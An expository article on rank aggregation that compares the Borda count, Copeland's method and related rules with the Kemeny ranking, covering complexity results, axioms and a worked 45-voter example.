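# Borda, Copeland and Schulze as fast substitutes for the Kemeny ranking

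## The Kemeny ranking and why it is hard to compute

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same alternatives into one. The alternatives may be candidates in an election, web pages ranked by several search engines, universities in competing league tables, or drivers over a season of races. Each input ranking counts as one voter's ballot, whether the voter is a person, a search engine or a race, and the ballots together form the profile.

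In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots, counting one disagreement each time a voter orders a pair of alternatives the opposite way. His rule is the only one that satisfies a certain short list of axioms, and under a simple model of voter error it returns the most probable true ranking. However, nobody knows an algorithm that finds the Kemeny ranking quickly for every set of ballots, and there is strong reason to think that none exists. Many users therefore turn to faster methods, such as the Borda count, which awards points for positions, Copeland's method, which counts pairwise victories, and the Schulze method, which compares chains of pairwise victories.

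### Pairs, majorities and cycles

Kemeny's rule uses only the pairwise counts from a profile. Let there be $n$ voters and $m$ alternatives, and let $N(a,b)$ be the number of voters who rank $a$ above $b$. These numbers form the pairwise matrix. The majority margin of $a$ over $b$ is $N(a,b)-N(b,a)$, and $a$ beats $b$ if this margin is positive and ties with $b$ if it is zero. The majority graph has an arrow from the winner to the loser of every untied pair. If there are no ties, which is always the case when an odd number of voters each rank every alternative, the graph has an arrow between any two alternatives and is called a tournament.

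An alternative that beats every other one is a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. One that loses to every other is a Condorcet loser. A profile need not have either, because majorities can run in a circle. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, give a small case with three voters and four alternatives, here renamed:

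- first voter: x, y, z, w
- second voter: z, x, w, y
- third voter: y, z, w, x

Two voters out of three rank x above y, two rank y above z, and two rank z above x. Each ballot is a ranking, but the majorities form a loop, called a majority cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three majorities. The fourth alternative, w, loses to each of the others, so it is a Condorcet loser. The split into {x, y, z} followed by {w} is an example of a Condorcet partition, an ordered division of the alternatives into blocks in which every member of an earlier block beats every member of a later one.

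### Distance and the cost of overruling a majority

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they order differently, which is also the number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to turn one ranking into the other. It runs from 0 for identical rankings to $m(m-1)/2$ for exact opposites. The Kemeny score of a ranking is its total Kendall tau distance to all the ballots. A Kemeny ranking is one with the lowest possible score, and there can be several. In the three-voter profile above, the rankings (x, y, z, w), (y, z, x, w) and (z, x, y, w) all have the minimum score of 6, and each breaks the cycle at a different point.

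A second way to write the score makes the problem much easier to see. Take a pair in which $a$ beats $b$. A ranking that puts $a$ first disagrees with the minority, $N(b,a)$ voters. A ranking that puts $b$ first disagrees with the majority, $N(a,b)$ voters, which is the same minority count plus the margin. The minority count is therefore unavoidable, and only the margin depends on the choice. Summing over all pairs gives, for any ranking $r$,

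$$\text{score}(r)=\sum_{\{a,b\}}\min\big(N(a,b),N(b,a)\big)\;+\sum_{\substack{a\text{ beats }b\\ r\text{ puts }b\text{ above }a}}\big(N(a,b)-N(b,a)\big).$$

The first sum is the same for every ranking of a given profile. The second is the total margin of the majorities that the ranking overrules, so a Kemeny ranking is one that minimizes this total. A tied pair contributes the same amount whichever way it is ranked. If a profile has no ties and its majority graph has no cycle, exactly one ranking agrees with every majority. Its second sum is zero, and it is the only Kemeny ranking. All the difficulty comes from cycles, since any ranking must overrule at least one majority in each of them.

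### The 45-voter example

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) uses a profile with 45 voters and five alternatives, which is small enough to solve by hand but still produces different results under different methods. The table lists the ballots, with the best alternative on the left, and the distance from each ballot to the ranking E, B, A, D, C.

| Voters | Ballot | Distance to EBADC | Disagreements |
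|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ACBED | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | ADECB | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | BEDAC | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | CABED | 7 | 21 |
| 7 | CAEBD | 6 | 42 |
| 2 | CBADE | 7 | 14 |
| 7 | DCEBA | 6 | 42 |
| 8 | EBADC | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 190, the Kemeny score of E, B, A, D, C. Showing that no ranking has a better score requires the pairwise matrix, where each entry is the number of voters who rank the row's alternative above the column's.

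| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 | 26 | 30 | 22 |
| B | 25 | – | 16 | 33 | 18 |
| C | 19 | 29 | – | 17 | 24 |
| D | 15 | 12 | 28 | – | 14 |
| E | 23 | 27 | 21 | 31 | – |

Every alternative wins at least one contest and loses at least one, so there is neither a Condorcet winner nor a Condorcet loser. The smaller counts in the ten pairs are 20, 19, 15, 22, 16, 12, 18, 17, 21 and 14. They sum to 174, so no ranking can score below 174.

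Every cycle passes through C. The majorities among the other four candidates all agree with the order E, B, A, D. But C beats B (by 13) and E (by 3) and loses to A (by 7) and D (by 11), so any position for C in that order overrules at least one majority. Putting C first overrules the majorities for A and D over C and adds 18 to the score. Putting C last overrules those for C over B and E and adds 16. The three positions in between add 21, 34 and 27. Reordering the other four can reduce the amount that C adds, but it also overrules majorities among them. The best such order is A, C, E, B, D, which overrules D over C, B over A and E over A and adds 11 + 5 + 1 = 17. The unique Kemeny ranking is therefore E, B, A, D, C, which eight voters cast as their ballot and which has a score of 174 + 16 = 190.

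The two next-best rankings are A, C, E, B, D, which scores 191, and C, E, B, A, D, which scores 192. Their score gaps, the percentages by which their scores exceed the minimum, are 0.5% and 1.1%. Yet these two rankings and the Kemeny ranking each put a different alternative first, and A, C, E, B, D orders five of the ten pairs differently from the Kemeny ranking. A ranking can therefore have a tiny score gap and still be very different from the Kemeny ranking. Even the worst ranking here has a score gap of only 37%. Any ranking and its reverse together collect 45 × 10 = 450 disagreements, so C, D, A, B, E, the reverse of the Kemeny ranking, has the highest score, 260.

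### From 1989 to three voters

Five alternatives can be ranked in 120 ways, and a computer can try them all. Ten can be ranked in 3.6 million ways, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A clever algorithm need not try every ranking, so complexity theorists ask whether some algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the size of the input. Borda, Copeland and Schulze all run in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm.

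John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the problem of finding a smallest feedback arc set of a directed graph, which is a smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. This problem was already known to be NP-hard. It is connected to Kemeny rankings because, by the overruled-majorities formula, the majorities that a Kemeny ranking overrules form a feedback arc set with the lowest total margin in the majority graph.

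A hardness proof also needs a link in the other direction, from an arbitrary graph to a profile. David McGarvey gave a construction for this in 1953. It adds two voters for each arrow from $a$ to $b$. One ranks $a$, then $b$, then all the rest in some fixed order; the other ranks the rest in the reverse of that order, then $a$, then $b$. Both ballots place $a$ above $b$, and they cancel on every other pair. The finished profile has the given graph as its majority graph, with every margin equal to 2, so a fast algorithm for Kemeny rankings would also give a fast way to find smallest feedback arc sets.

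McGarvey's profiles need two voters for every arrow, which left open whether the problem becomes easy when there are only a few voters. This matters for web search, where a few search engines rank a very large number of pages. *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) showed that the problem is still hard with four voters. The proof places a new alternative in the middle of every arrow, which does not change the size of the smallest feedback arc set, and shows that four ballots are enough to produce the resulting graph. The published version contained a small error, which Therese Biedl, Franz Brandenburg and Xiaotie Deng repaired in 2009. Adding two exactly opposite ballots changes no margin, so the problem is also hard for every larger even number of voters. With two voters it is easy, because either ballot is itself a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues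 wrote that the case of three voters was open.

Hardness was more difficult to prove for odd numbers of voters because their majority graphs cannot be sparse. With an even number of voters a pair can tie, which removes an arrow from the graph, so a proof can use sparse graphs. An odd number of voters produces a tournament, with an arrow between every pair. Whether smallest feedback arc sets are hard to find in tournaments was posed as an open problem in 1992, and Noga Alon and Vincent Conitzer each proved in 2006 that they are. This did not settle the question for a small, fixed number of voters, because a small electorate cannot produce every tournament. Three voters can produce any tournament on up to seven alternatives, but they cannot produce 96 of the 6,880 different tournaments on eight. In *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting with a Constant Number of Voters*, Bachmeier,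 Brandt and colleagues (2017) showed that seven voters can produce slightly modified versions of the tournaments in Conitzer's proof. Seven was the first fixed odd number of voters for which Kemeny's rule was proved hard, which left only three and five unresolved.

Peters (2026) settled the cases of three and five voters in July 2026, in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. Some of Conitzer's tournaments cannot be produced with three voters, so the proof needed a new family of tournaments, which an AI model found. Dominik Peters, a researcher at Université Paris Dauphine and a co-author of the seven-voter result, had been asking language models about five voters for some time with little success. Then GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a mode of OpenAI's model that makes heavy use of subagents, found a proof for five voters in a single run of about 6 hours and 45 minutes. Starting from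 that proof and some notes by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it found a proof for three voters after roughly four more hours. Peters simplified the argument with the help of both models, wrote the paper, and had the correctness of the construction checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

In *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same theorem in the same month. The complexity of Kemeny's rule is now known for every fixed number of voters. The rule is easy to compute for one or two voters and NP-hard for every fixed number from three upwards. Many surveys and reference works are out of date because they still describe three voters as an open case or give seven as the smallest odd number known to be hard.

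Someone who uses a faster method may want to know whether the ranking it returns is a Kemeny ranking. The ranking's score is quick to compute, but Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that deciding whether no other ranking has a lower score is coNP-complete. A single ranking with a lower score is a short proof that the answer is no, but a yes has no short proof in general unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, and most theorists think they are not. A fast method can therefore return a Kemeny ranking without its user having any quick, general way to confirm it.

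The other question is whether a given alternative comes first in some Kemeny ranking. This is formally harder still, because it is complete for $\Theta_2^p$, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with one batch of queries to an NP oracle. Asking only for the winner therefore does not make Kemeny's rule tractable. Madarasi proved that winner determination is this hard even for three voters, as Peters had thought likely, and also proved the recognition result for three voters.

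### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness describes worst-case difficulty as profiles grow without limit. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can compute the Kemeny ranking quickly for every profile. This does not show how often hard profiles occur or how large a profile must be before the computation becomes slow.

Size here means the number of alternatives. The ballots matter only through the pairwise matrix, so once that is filled in, a million ballots over five alternatives are no harder to handle than 45. The profiles in the hardness proofs have few voters and a vast number of alternatives. Peters's construction turns a graph with ten vertices into a profile unlike any election or league table, with almost 880 million alternatives in a pattern chosen to make the proof work. Smaller hard profiles may well exist, but the theorem does not establish how small they can be, and exact solvers often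 handle profiles with far too many alternatives to try every ranking.

The Kemeny ranking is also easy to compute when every majority contains more than two thirds of the voters. Suppose that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x in such a profile. Fewer than a third of the voters dissent from each majority, so at least one voter agrees with all three and would have to rank x above y, y above z and z above x, which is impossible. Since any tournament with a cycle contains a cycle of length three, the profile has no majority cycles, and sorting the alternatives by majority gives the Kemeny ranking. Madarasi showed that, for any fixed number of voters from three up, the problem is NP-hard if the guaranteed size of the majorities is two thirds or less. A 2-to-1 majority among three voters is exactly two thirds. In the 45-voter example, only two of the ten majorities are larger than two thirds,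 B over D with 33 voters and E over D with 31.

The two-thirds condition is sufficient but not necessary, since many profiles with narrow majorities also have no cycles. Bachmeier and colleagues examined PrefLib, a public library of preference data that includes elections, sushi tastings, film ratings and Formula 1 seasons, with between 4 and about 44,000 voters per data set. At the time, 354 of its data sets had a majority graph without ties. In 294 of these (83%), the graph had no cycle, so finding the Kemeny ranking required no search. This share is weak evidence about real profiles in general, because the library holds whatever researchers contributed and the count excludes another 185 majority graphs with ties. The count also mixes small profiles with large ones, and the two largest of the 354 graphs, with 240 and 242 alternatives, both had cycles.

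## The Borda count

The Borda count turns each ballot into points. With $m$ alternatives, a voter's first choice receives $m-1$ points, the second $m-2$, and so on down to 0 for the last. An alternative's Borda score is its total over all ballots, and the ranking sorts the alternatives by score, with equal scores tied. Some authors award $m$ points for first place and 1 for last. If every voter ranks everything, this adds one point per voter to each total and leaves the order unchanged.

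The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval officer who presented it to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770, although Nicholas of Cusa had proposed it in the fifteenth century. *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (De Grazia, 1953), which includes an English translation of Borda's memoir, reports that the Academy used the method for a time to elect its officers. According to *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025), Slovenia uses the Borda count to elect the parliamentary representatives of its Italian and Hungarian minorities, and American sports awards use variants with extra points for first place.

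Borda argued that the steps between places should be equal because a ballot does not show their relative sizes. If a voter ranks A, B, C, there is no reason to place B nearer to A than to C, so the two steps should count the same. Ranking A two places above C therefore counts for twice as much as ranking A one place above B. Kemeny's rule has no such weighting, since it counts a voter's preference for A over C as one pair however many alternatives lie between them.

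### Borda scores from the pairwise matrix

The points that a ballot gives to an alternative equal the number of alternatives below it on that ballot. Summing over voters therefore counts every instance of a voter ranking $a$ above something else. Grouping those instances by opponent gives

$$\text{Borda}(a)=\sum_{b\neq a}N(a,b),$$

which is the sum of $a$'s row in the pairwise matrix. Borda's memoir proves this for three candidates. A first place is worth two votes in the pairwise contests, a second place one and a third place none. Borda regarded position points and pairwise elections as two forms of the same procedure, and recommended the points only because a long list of candidates would require too many separate elections.

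Since $N(a,b)$ is half the sum of $n$ and $a$'s margin over $b$, an alternative's Borda score also equals $n(m-1)/2$ plus half the sum of its margins. Borda and Kemeny use the same matrix, and both take the size of every majority into account. However, Borda adds up each row before comparing alternatives, so a large win over one opponent can make up for a loss to another.

The 45-voter example shows the effect. Its rows add up as follows.

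| Alternative | Votes against the other four | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| E | 23 + 27 + 21 + 31 | 102 |
| A | 20 + 26 + 30 + 22 | 98 |
| B | 25 + 16 + 33 + 18 | 92 |
| C | 19 + 29 + 17 + 24 | 89 |
| D | 15 + 12 + 28 + 14 | 69 |

The Borda ranking is E, A, B, C, D, and the Kemeny ranking is E, B, A, D, C. They agree on the winner and differ on two pairs. B beats A by 25 votes to 20, but A has the higher Borda score, mainly because A receives 26 votes against C and B only 16. D beats C by 28 to 17 but finishes 20 points behind C because it does so badly against A, B and E.

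The two reversed pairs have margins of 5 and 11, so the Borda ranking's Kemeny score is 206 and the minimum is 190, a score gap of 8.4%. A user who cares mostly about first place would still prefer this ranking to A, C, E, B, D, which has a much smaller gap but the wrong winner.

### A majority favourite in second place

Borda can also miss the Kemeny ranking when there is no cycle and the Kemeny ranking is easy to find. Suppose that three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. A is the first choice of a majority and beats each of the others by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda scores are

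- A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
- B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
- C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

and B wins. Methods that always place a Condorcet winner first satisfy the Condorcet criterion, and this profile proves that Borda does not. Three of the five voters even cast the same complete ballot, A, B, C, which is also the Kemeny ranking, and Borda still returns B, A, C. The Kemeny scores are 4 for A, B, C and 5 for B, A, C, so overruling a single majority with a margin of 1 produces a score gap of 25%. The possible damage does have a limit, since Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra proved in 2006 that a Borda ranking's Kemeny score is at most five times the minimum.

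Under Borda, a candidate with a majority of first places can lose. Fox and Bruyns applied five versions of Borda to ballots from 421 American ranked-choice elections from 2004 to 2023 and found that this happened rarely or never, depending on the version. Voters had filled in these ballots for other counting rules, though, and might have ranked the candidates differently if they had known that Borda would decide the result.

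### Added alternatives and clones

If C withdraws from the five-voter election, A beats B by 3 points to 2. C's presence therefore reverses the order of A and B, although no voter has changed their mind about them and all five think C worse than B. Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids this. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, no reasonable ranking method fully satisfies that condition, but Kemeny's rule satisfies a weaker, "local" version. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters describe this version, due to the economist Peyton Young, in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*. It requires that deleting the first or last alternative in a ranking leave the order of the others unchanged. Borda fails even the local version, because removing C, which it ranked last, reverses A and B.

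B and C are also clones, since every voter ranks them next to each other. B's supporters could exploit this by nominating more of them. Suppose that $s$ of the $n$ voters prefer B to A, the rest prefer A to B, and everyone ranks $k$ clones directly below B. Then A scores $(n-s)(k+1)$ and B scores $nk+s$, so B overtakes A as soon as

$$k>\frac{n-2s}{s}.$$

With no clones, A wins whenever its supporters are a majority. But a 40% minority needs only one clone to win, and a 10% minority needs nine. A remains the Condorcet winner in each case, so every Kemeny ranking still places it first. Clones can change the Kemeny result in other profiles, but they cannot keep a Condorcet winner from coming first.

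In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Eric Maskin (2025) defends Borda's sensitivity to other alternatives. He considers an election in which 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. Borda puts x first. If the 45% move z to the bottom, y overtakes x, though nobody has changed their order of x and y. Maskin finds this reasonable because a voter who places z between x and y probably sees a larger difference between them than one who places them side by side. This inference assumes symmetry, meaning that an observer has no prior reason to expect any alternative to have a different pattern of utilities from the others. Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition so that the order of x and y may also depend on how many alternatives each voter places between them. Borda is the only method that satisfies this weaker condition together with some mild axioms that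 most voting methods satisfy.

This defence relies on the symmetry assumption, which is plausible if someone chooses the method before anyone knows what it will rank, as Maskin supposes, but not if candidates know the method and can recruit clones. Two voters in the five-voter profile place C between B and A, but if C is a near-copy of B, this is not evidence that they feel strongly about the choice between B and A.

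### What a Condorcet winner is still sure of

Under Borda, a Condorcet winner cannot come last. The scores in a profile add up to $nm(m-1)/2$, so the average score is $n(m-1)/2$. A Condorcet winner gets more than $n/2$ votes in each of its $m-1$ contests, so its score is above average. By the same argument, a Condorcet loser scores below average and cannot come first. If a profile has both, the winner therefore ranks above the loser. In the five-voter profile, the average is 5 and A scores 6.

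Nothing stronger holds in general. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, prove that any alternative with an above-average score can be a Condorcet winner in some profile with the same Borda scores, up to a common multiple of the differences from the average. With enough voters, a Condorcet winner can therefore come second from last. They also give two profiles of three voters with identical scores:

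- x, y, z; x, y, z; y, z, x
- x, z, y; y, x, z; y, x, z

In both profiles, x and y score 4 and z scores 1. But x is the Condorcet winner in the first profile and y in the second, so no procedure that uses only the Borda scores can reliably find the Condorcet winner. Borda and Kemeny are still weakly linked in general. Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin proved in 2000 that every Kemeny ranking places the Borda winner above the Borda loser.

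### Young's four axioms

In 1974 Young proved that Borda is the only method of choosing winners, with ties allowed, that satisfies four axioms:

- **Neutrality.** The method treats all alternatives alike, so swapping two names on every ballot swaps them in the result.
- **Faithfulness.** If there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
- **Consistency.** If two separate groups have some winners in common, exactly those alternatives win when the groups vote together.
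- **Cancellation.** If every pair of alternatives ties, all the alternatives tie.

Nitzan and Rubinstein's *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* (1981) gave a similar result for the complete ranking, with monotonicity in place of faithfulness. Consistency here applies to pairs. If both groups rank $a$ at least as high as $b$, so does the combined group, and it ranks $a$ strictly higher if either group did.

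Borda satisfies consistency because the scores of two groups of voters add up. As Maskin recounts, Young showed in 1975 that any method that satisfies consistency and treats voters and alternatives equally must be a scoring rule, which awards a fixed number of points for each place. Among scoring rules, only Borda satisfies cancellation, a theorem that Terzopoulou (2023) traces to Young's 1974 paper. To prove this for three alternatives, let the places be worth $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ points, and take two voters with the opposite ballots A, B, C and C, B, A. Every pair ties, so cancellation requires A's total, $s_1+s_3$, to equal B's, $2s_2$, which means the steps between places must be equal. This supports Borda's points without any assumption about how strongly voters feel.

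Reinforcement is a weaker axiom than consistency, because it applies only when two groups reach the same complete ranking. Borda satisfies both. Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement, as Lederer (2024) explains in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, but it does not satisfy consistency when used to choose winners. No Condorcet method that treats voters and alternatives equally can do so, and adding six voters to the five-voter profile is enough to prove it:

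- two voters: A, C, B
- two voters: C, B, A
- two voters: B, A, C

The preferences of the six voters alone form a symmetrical cycle, so any such method must declare a three-way tie. A therefore ties for first among the six and is the only winner among the original five. By consistency, A should be the only winner of the combined election. Yet among all eleven voters, B beats A by 6 to 5 and C by 7 to 4, so every Condorcet method elects B.

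The six voters add 6 points to each alternative's Borda score, so the differences in score stay the same and B wins both before and after. Kemeny's rule elects A before and B after. This does not breach reinforcement, because the two groups share no Kemeny ranking. The five voters have only A, B, C, and the six have only the rankings on their own ballots. Borda and Kemeny disagree here because a balanced cycle cancels out in the Borda scores, while Kemeny's rule counts its three majorities, which can decide a close contest once other voters break the symmetry.

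### Ties and incomplete ballots

Borda scores equal row sums if every ballot is complete, but many voters rank only a few alternatives, and many league tables list only the top of the field. When a voter ties some alternatives, each usually receives the average of the points for the places they share. For example, two alternatives tied for first out of four receive 2.5 points each. This is equivalent to counting half a vote for each side of every tied pair, so Borda scores still equal the row sums.

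*The Borda class* (Terzopoulou and Endriss, 2021) compares three conventions for scoring a ballot that ranks only its top $k$ of $m$ alternatives. The ranked alternatives receive their usual $m-1$ down to $m-k$ points under all three. Each unranked alternative receives 0 points under the pessimistic convention, $m-k-1$ under the optimistic one, and the average of these, $(m-k-1)/2$, under the averaged one. In the paper's example with four alternatives, one voter ranks only a, then b, another ranks only b, and the third ranks c, d, a, b.

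| Version | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | b |
| Optimistic | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | a and c |
| Averaged | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | a and b |

The same three ballots produce three different sets of winners. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that only the averaged version ranks alternatives by the sum of their majority margins, and that it is the only one in a broad family of such conventions that satisfies Young's cancellation axiom. It is therefore the natural version to compare with Kemeny when both methods work from the same majority margins.

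The convention also affects how people vote. Fox and Bruyns describe an "untreated" version, close to the pessimistic one, that gives full points to ranked candidates and none to the others. It rewards voters who list only their favourite, since their ballots then give no points to rivals. The "modified" Borda count gives $k$ points to the first of $k$ ranked candidates, which removes that incentive but penalizes short ballots heavily. In a five-candidate election with 5 points for first place and 1 for last, a complete ballot distributes 15 points. A ballot with three names distributes 12 points under the untreated version, 6 under the modified version and 15 under the averaged version. Fox and Bruyns prefer the averaged version because it gives every ballot the same total weight. Their data include an election with 66 candidates, where few voters could produce a meaningful complete ranking.

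### Nanson's and Baldwin's repairs

Two elimination methods use Borda's points but satisfy the Condorcet criterion. Joseph Baldwin's method (1926) removes the alternative with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores without it, and repeats, ranking the alternatives in reverse order of removal. Edward Nanson's method (1882) removes every alternative with an average or lower score in each round. A Condorcet winner always scores above average, whichever rivals remain, so neither method can eliminate it before the end. In the five-voter profile, Baldwin's method removes C and then B, which gives the Kemeny ranking A, B, C. In the 45-voter example, it removes D, B, C and A in that order. The resulting ranking, E, A, C, B, D, has a Kemeny score of 193 and a score gap of 1.6%, compared with 8.4% for Borda. Nanson's method removes C and D together and then A and B together, so E is first,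 A and B tie for second, and C and D tie for last. Goto and Nakada prove that neither method satisfies Young's consistency. Balanced cycles again cause the failure, because they don't affect the differences between scores while all the alternatives remain but can change them after an elimination.

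## Copeland's method

Copeland's method ranks alternatives by the number of majority contests they win. To apply it, compare each alternative with every other one, award a point for each win and nothing for each loss, and sort by the totals. If a contest ends in a tie, each side usually receives half a point. In symbols, with $\alpha$ as the value of a tie,

$$\text{Copeland}(a)=\#\{b: N(a,b)>N(b,a)\}+\alpha\,\#\{b\neq a: N(a,b)=N(b,a)\}.$$

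The method is named after the mathematician Arthur Copeland, who proposed it in an unpublished seminar paper at the University of Michigan in 1951. The Catalan philosopher and missionary Ramon Llull had already described a version in the thirteenth century. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) report in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* that Llull wanted a better way to choose abbots, abbesses and bishops, and that he gave both candidates in a tied contest a full point.

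The 45-voter example has no tied contests, so only the wins matter.

| Alternative | Beats | Loses to | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A, B, D | C | 3 |
| A | C, D | B, E | 2 |
| B | A, D | C, E | 2 |
| C | B, E | A, D | 2 |
| D | C | A, B, E | 1 |

Copeland's method ranks E first and D last, with A, B and C tied in between. Recounting wins within the tied group does not break the tie, because A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, so each has one win. No tie-break can produce the Kemeny ranking E, B, A, D, C, because Copeland's method places D below C.

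### Direction without size

Unlike Borda and Kemeny, Copeland uses only the signs of the majority margins, so E's 23–22 win over A counts as much as its 31–14 win over D.

Copeland scores change only when a majority changes sides, so a ballot change can alter the Kemeny ranking without affecting them. Five voters in the example cast the ballot A, D, E, C, B. If one of them swaps E and C, C's lead over E grows from 24–21 to 25–20 and no other count changes. Every Copeland score stays the same, but the Kemeny ranking becomes A, C, E, B, D, with a different winner. When a majority does change sides, Copeland scores can change abruptly. If one of the eight E, B, A, D, C voters instead moves A to the top, A beats E by 23 to 22. A is then the only Copeland winner, and E falls into a three-way tie for second. The Kemeny winner also changes to A.

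Copeland's method ignores margins, and it can also overrule more majorities than necessary. With E first and D last, any order of the other three overrules at least three of the ten majorities: C over E, D over C, and one in the cycle among A, B and C. The Kemeny ranking overrules only two. Nokhrin and Patrakeev (2025) proved in *Axiomatic and Erdős–Moon approaches to tournament rankings* that sorting by wins always contradicts fewer than three quarters of the contests, but that in some tournaments it must contradict nearly that share. Every tournament has a ranking that contradicts at most half, because reversing a ranking that contradicts more than half gives one that contradicts less than half. Even so, a Copeland ranking's Kemeny score is never more than four times the minimum.

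A common argument for Copeland is that its winner is the closest to being a Condorcet winner, because it needs the fewest contests reversed. In the 45-voter example, E needs one reversal, while A, B and C each need two. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) argues that closeness should instead be measured by how many voters would have to change their ballots. In its example, D loses to each of three rivals by a single vote, while the rivals form a cycle in which each loses once, by more than 200 votes. One changed ballot would make D the Condorcet winner, and any other candidate would need over 100, yet Copeland ranks D last. This is a good objection to that defence of Copeland, but not a reason to prefer Kemeny, which also ranks D last because D is the Condorcet loser.

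### Why ties are common

With $m$ alternatives and no tied contests, each Copeland score is a whole number from 0 to $m-1$, so the scores can all differ only if each number occurs once. The top alternative must then beat all the others, the second must beat all but the first, and so on, which rules out cycles. Every majority cycle therefore forces a tie somewhere in the Copeland ranking. If the ranking has no ties, it agrees with every majority and so is the Kemeny ranking. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) scores each alternative by wins minus losses and finds that the smallest gap between any two scores is always 0 or 2.

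First place is especially likely to be tied when there is no Condorcet winner. The following counts assume that no contests are tied. In a three-way cycle, each alternative has one win. With four alternatives, there are six wins in total and no alternative has more than two, so at least two tie for first with two wins each. Five is the smallest number of alternatives at which Copeland can pick a single winner that is not a Condorcet winner. That winner has three wins, and the other four alternatives have seven in total with at most two each, so their scores must be 2, 2, 2 and 1. The three-way tie for second place in the 45-voter example is therefore unavoidable when there are five alternatives and such a winner.

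Adding voters does not eliminate Copeland ties. A single extra ballot often breaks a tie in Borda scores, but a Copeland tie persists until a pairwise majority reverses. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, analysed elections in which every voter picks a ranking uniformly at random. As the number of voters $n$ grows, the probability of a tie for first place falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ under Borda and Schulze, but does not fall towards zero under Copeland. In simulations reported in *Split Cycle* (2020), the share of profiles with several Copeland winners likewise hardly depended on the number of voters.

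Random ballots produce far more cycles than most real ones. Among 307 real profiles from PrefLib, Xia found a tie for first place in 2.6% under Copeland, compared with 1.6% under Borda. A user who needs only a winner may therefore rarely see a tie. These figures do not cover ties below first place, which matter to anyone who needs a complete ranking.

### Breaking the ties

The usual ways to break a tie are to compare Borda scores, margins of defeat or the records of beaten opponents, or to draw lots. They give very different results for A, B and C in the 45-voter example.

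| Tie-break | Ranking | Kemeny score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss | E, A, C, B, D | 193 | 1.6% |
| Wins of beaten opponents, then head-to-head | E, C, B, A, D | 195 | 2.6% |
| Ratings of beaten opponents | E, C, A, B, D | 200 | 5.3% |
| Borda score | E, A, B, C, D | 206 | 8.4% |
| Random order | any of six | 193 to 208 | 5.5% on average |

Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, recommends the smallest-loss rule for political elections with four or five finalists, partly because voters can easily understand it. If several candidates tie for the most wins, the rule elects the one with the narrowest defeat. The same comparison can also break a tie for second place. A's narrowest defeat is by 1 vote, C's by 7 and B's by 9, so the order is A, C, B. Comparing worst defeats instead (5, 11 and 13 votes) gives the same order here, but the two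 versions can differ when there are five or more alternatives.

Counting the wins of beaten opponents gives more credit for beating strong rivals. C beat B and E, which have five wins in total, while the opponents A beat have three in total, as do those B beat. C therefore ranks ahead of A and B, and B ranks ahead of A because it beat A. A more complex version gives each alternative a rating proportional to the sum of the ratings of the alternatives it beats. Nokhrin and Patrakeev show that such ratings exist whenever a chain of victories leads from every alternative to every other. In the 45-voter example, with C's rating set to 1, the ratings are about 1.13 for E, 0.83 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.54 for D. In other profiles, the ratings can order alternatives differently from their numbers of wins, so a user who wants to keep the Copeland order should use the ratings only to break ties.

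In this profile, the choice of tie-break alone changes the score gap from 1.6% to 9.5%, so a gap measured for "Copeland" may depend heavily on the tie-break. One profile is not enough to establish which tie-break is best.

### Tied contests

A tied contest between two alternatives is different from a tie between their Copeland scores. Tied contests are a particular concern for small panels with an even number of judges. Each alternative in a tied contest most commonly gets half a point, but Faliszewski and colleagues note that some authors use zero, and Llull used one.

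The choice can reverse the result. Suppose that six voters cast these ballots:

- a, b, c, d and b, c, d, a
- a, c, d, b and c, d, b, a
- a, d, b, c and d, b, c, a

Three voters put *a* first and three put it last, so *a* ties with each of the others. The others form a cycle in which *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d* and *d* beats *b*, each by 4 to 2.

| Value of a tie | Score of a | Score of b, c and d | Place of a |
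|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | last |
| ½ | 1.5 | 1.5 | tied with all |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | first |

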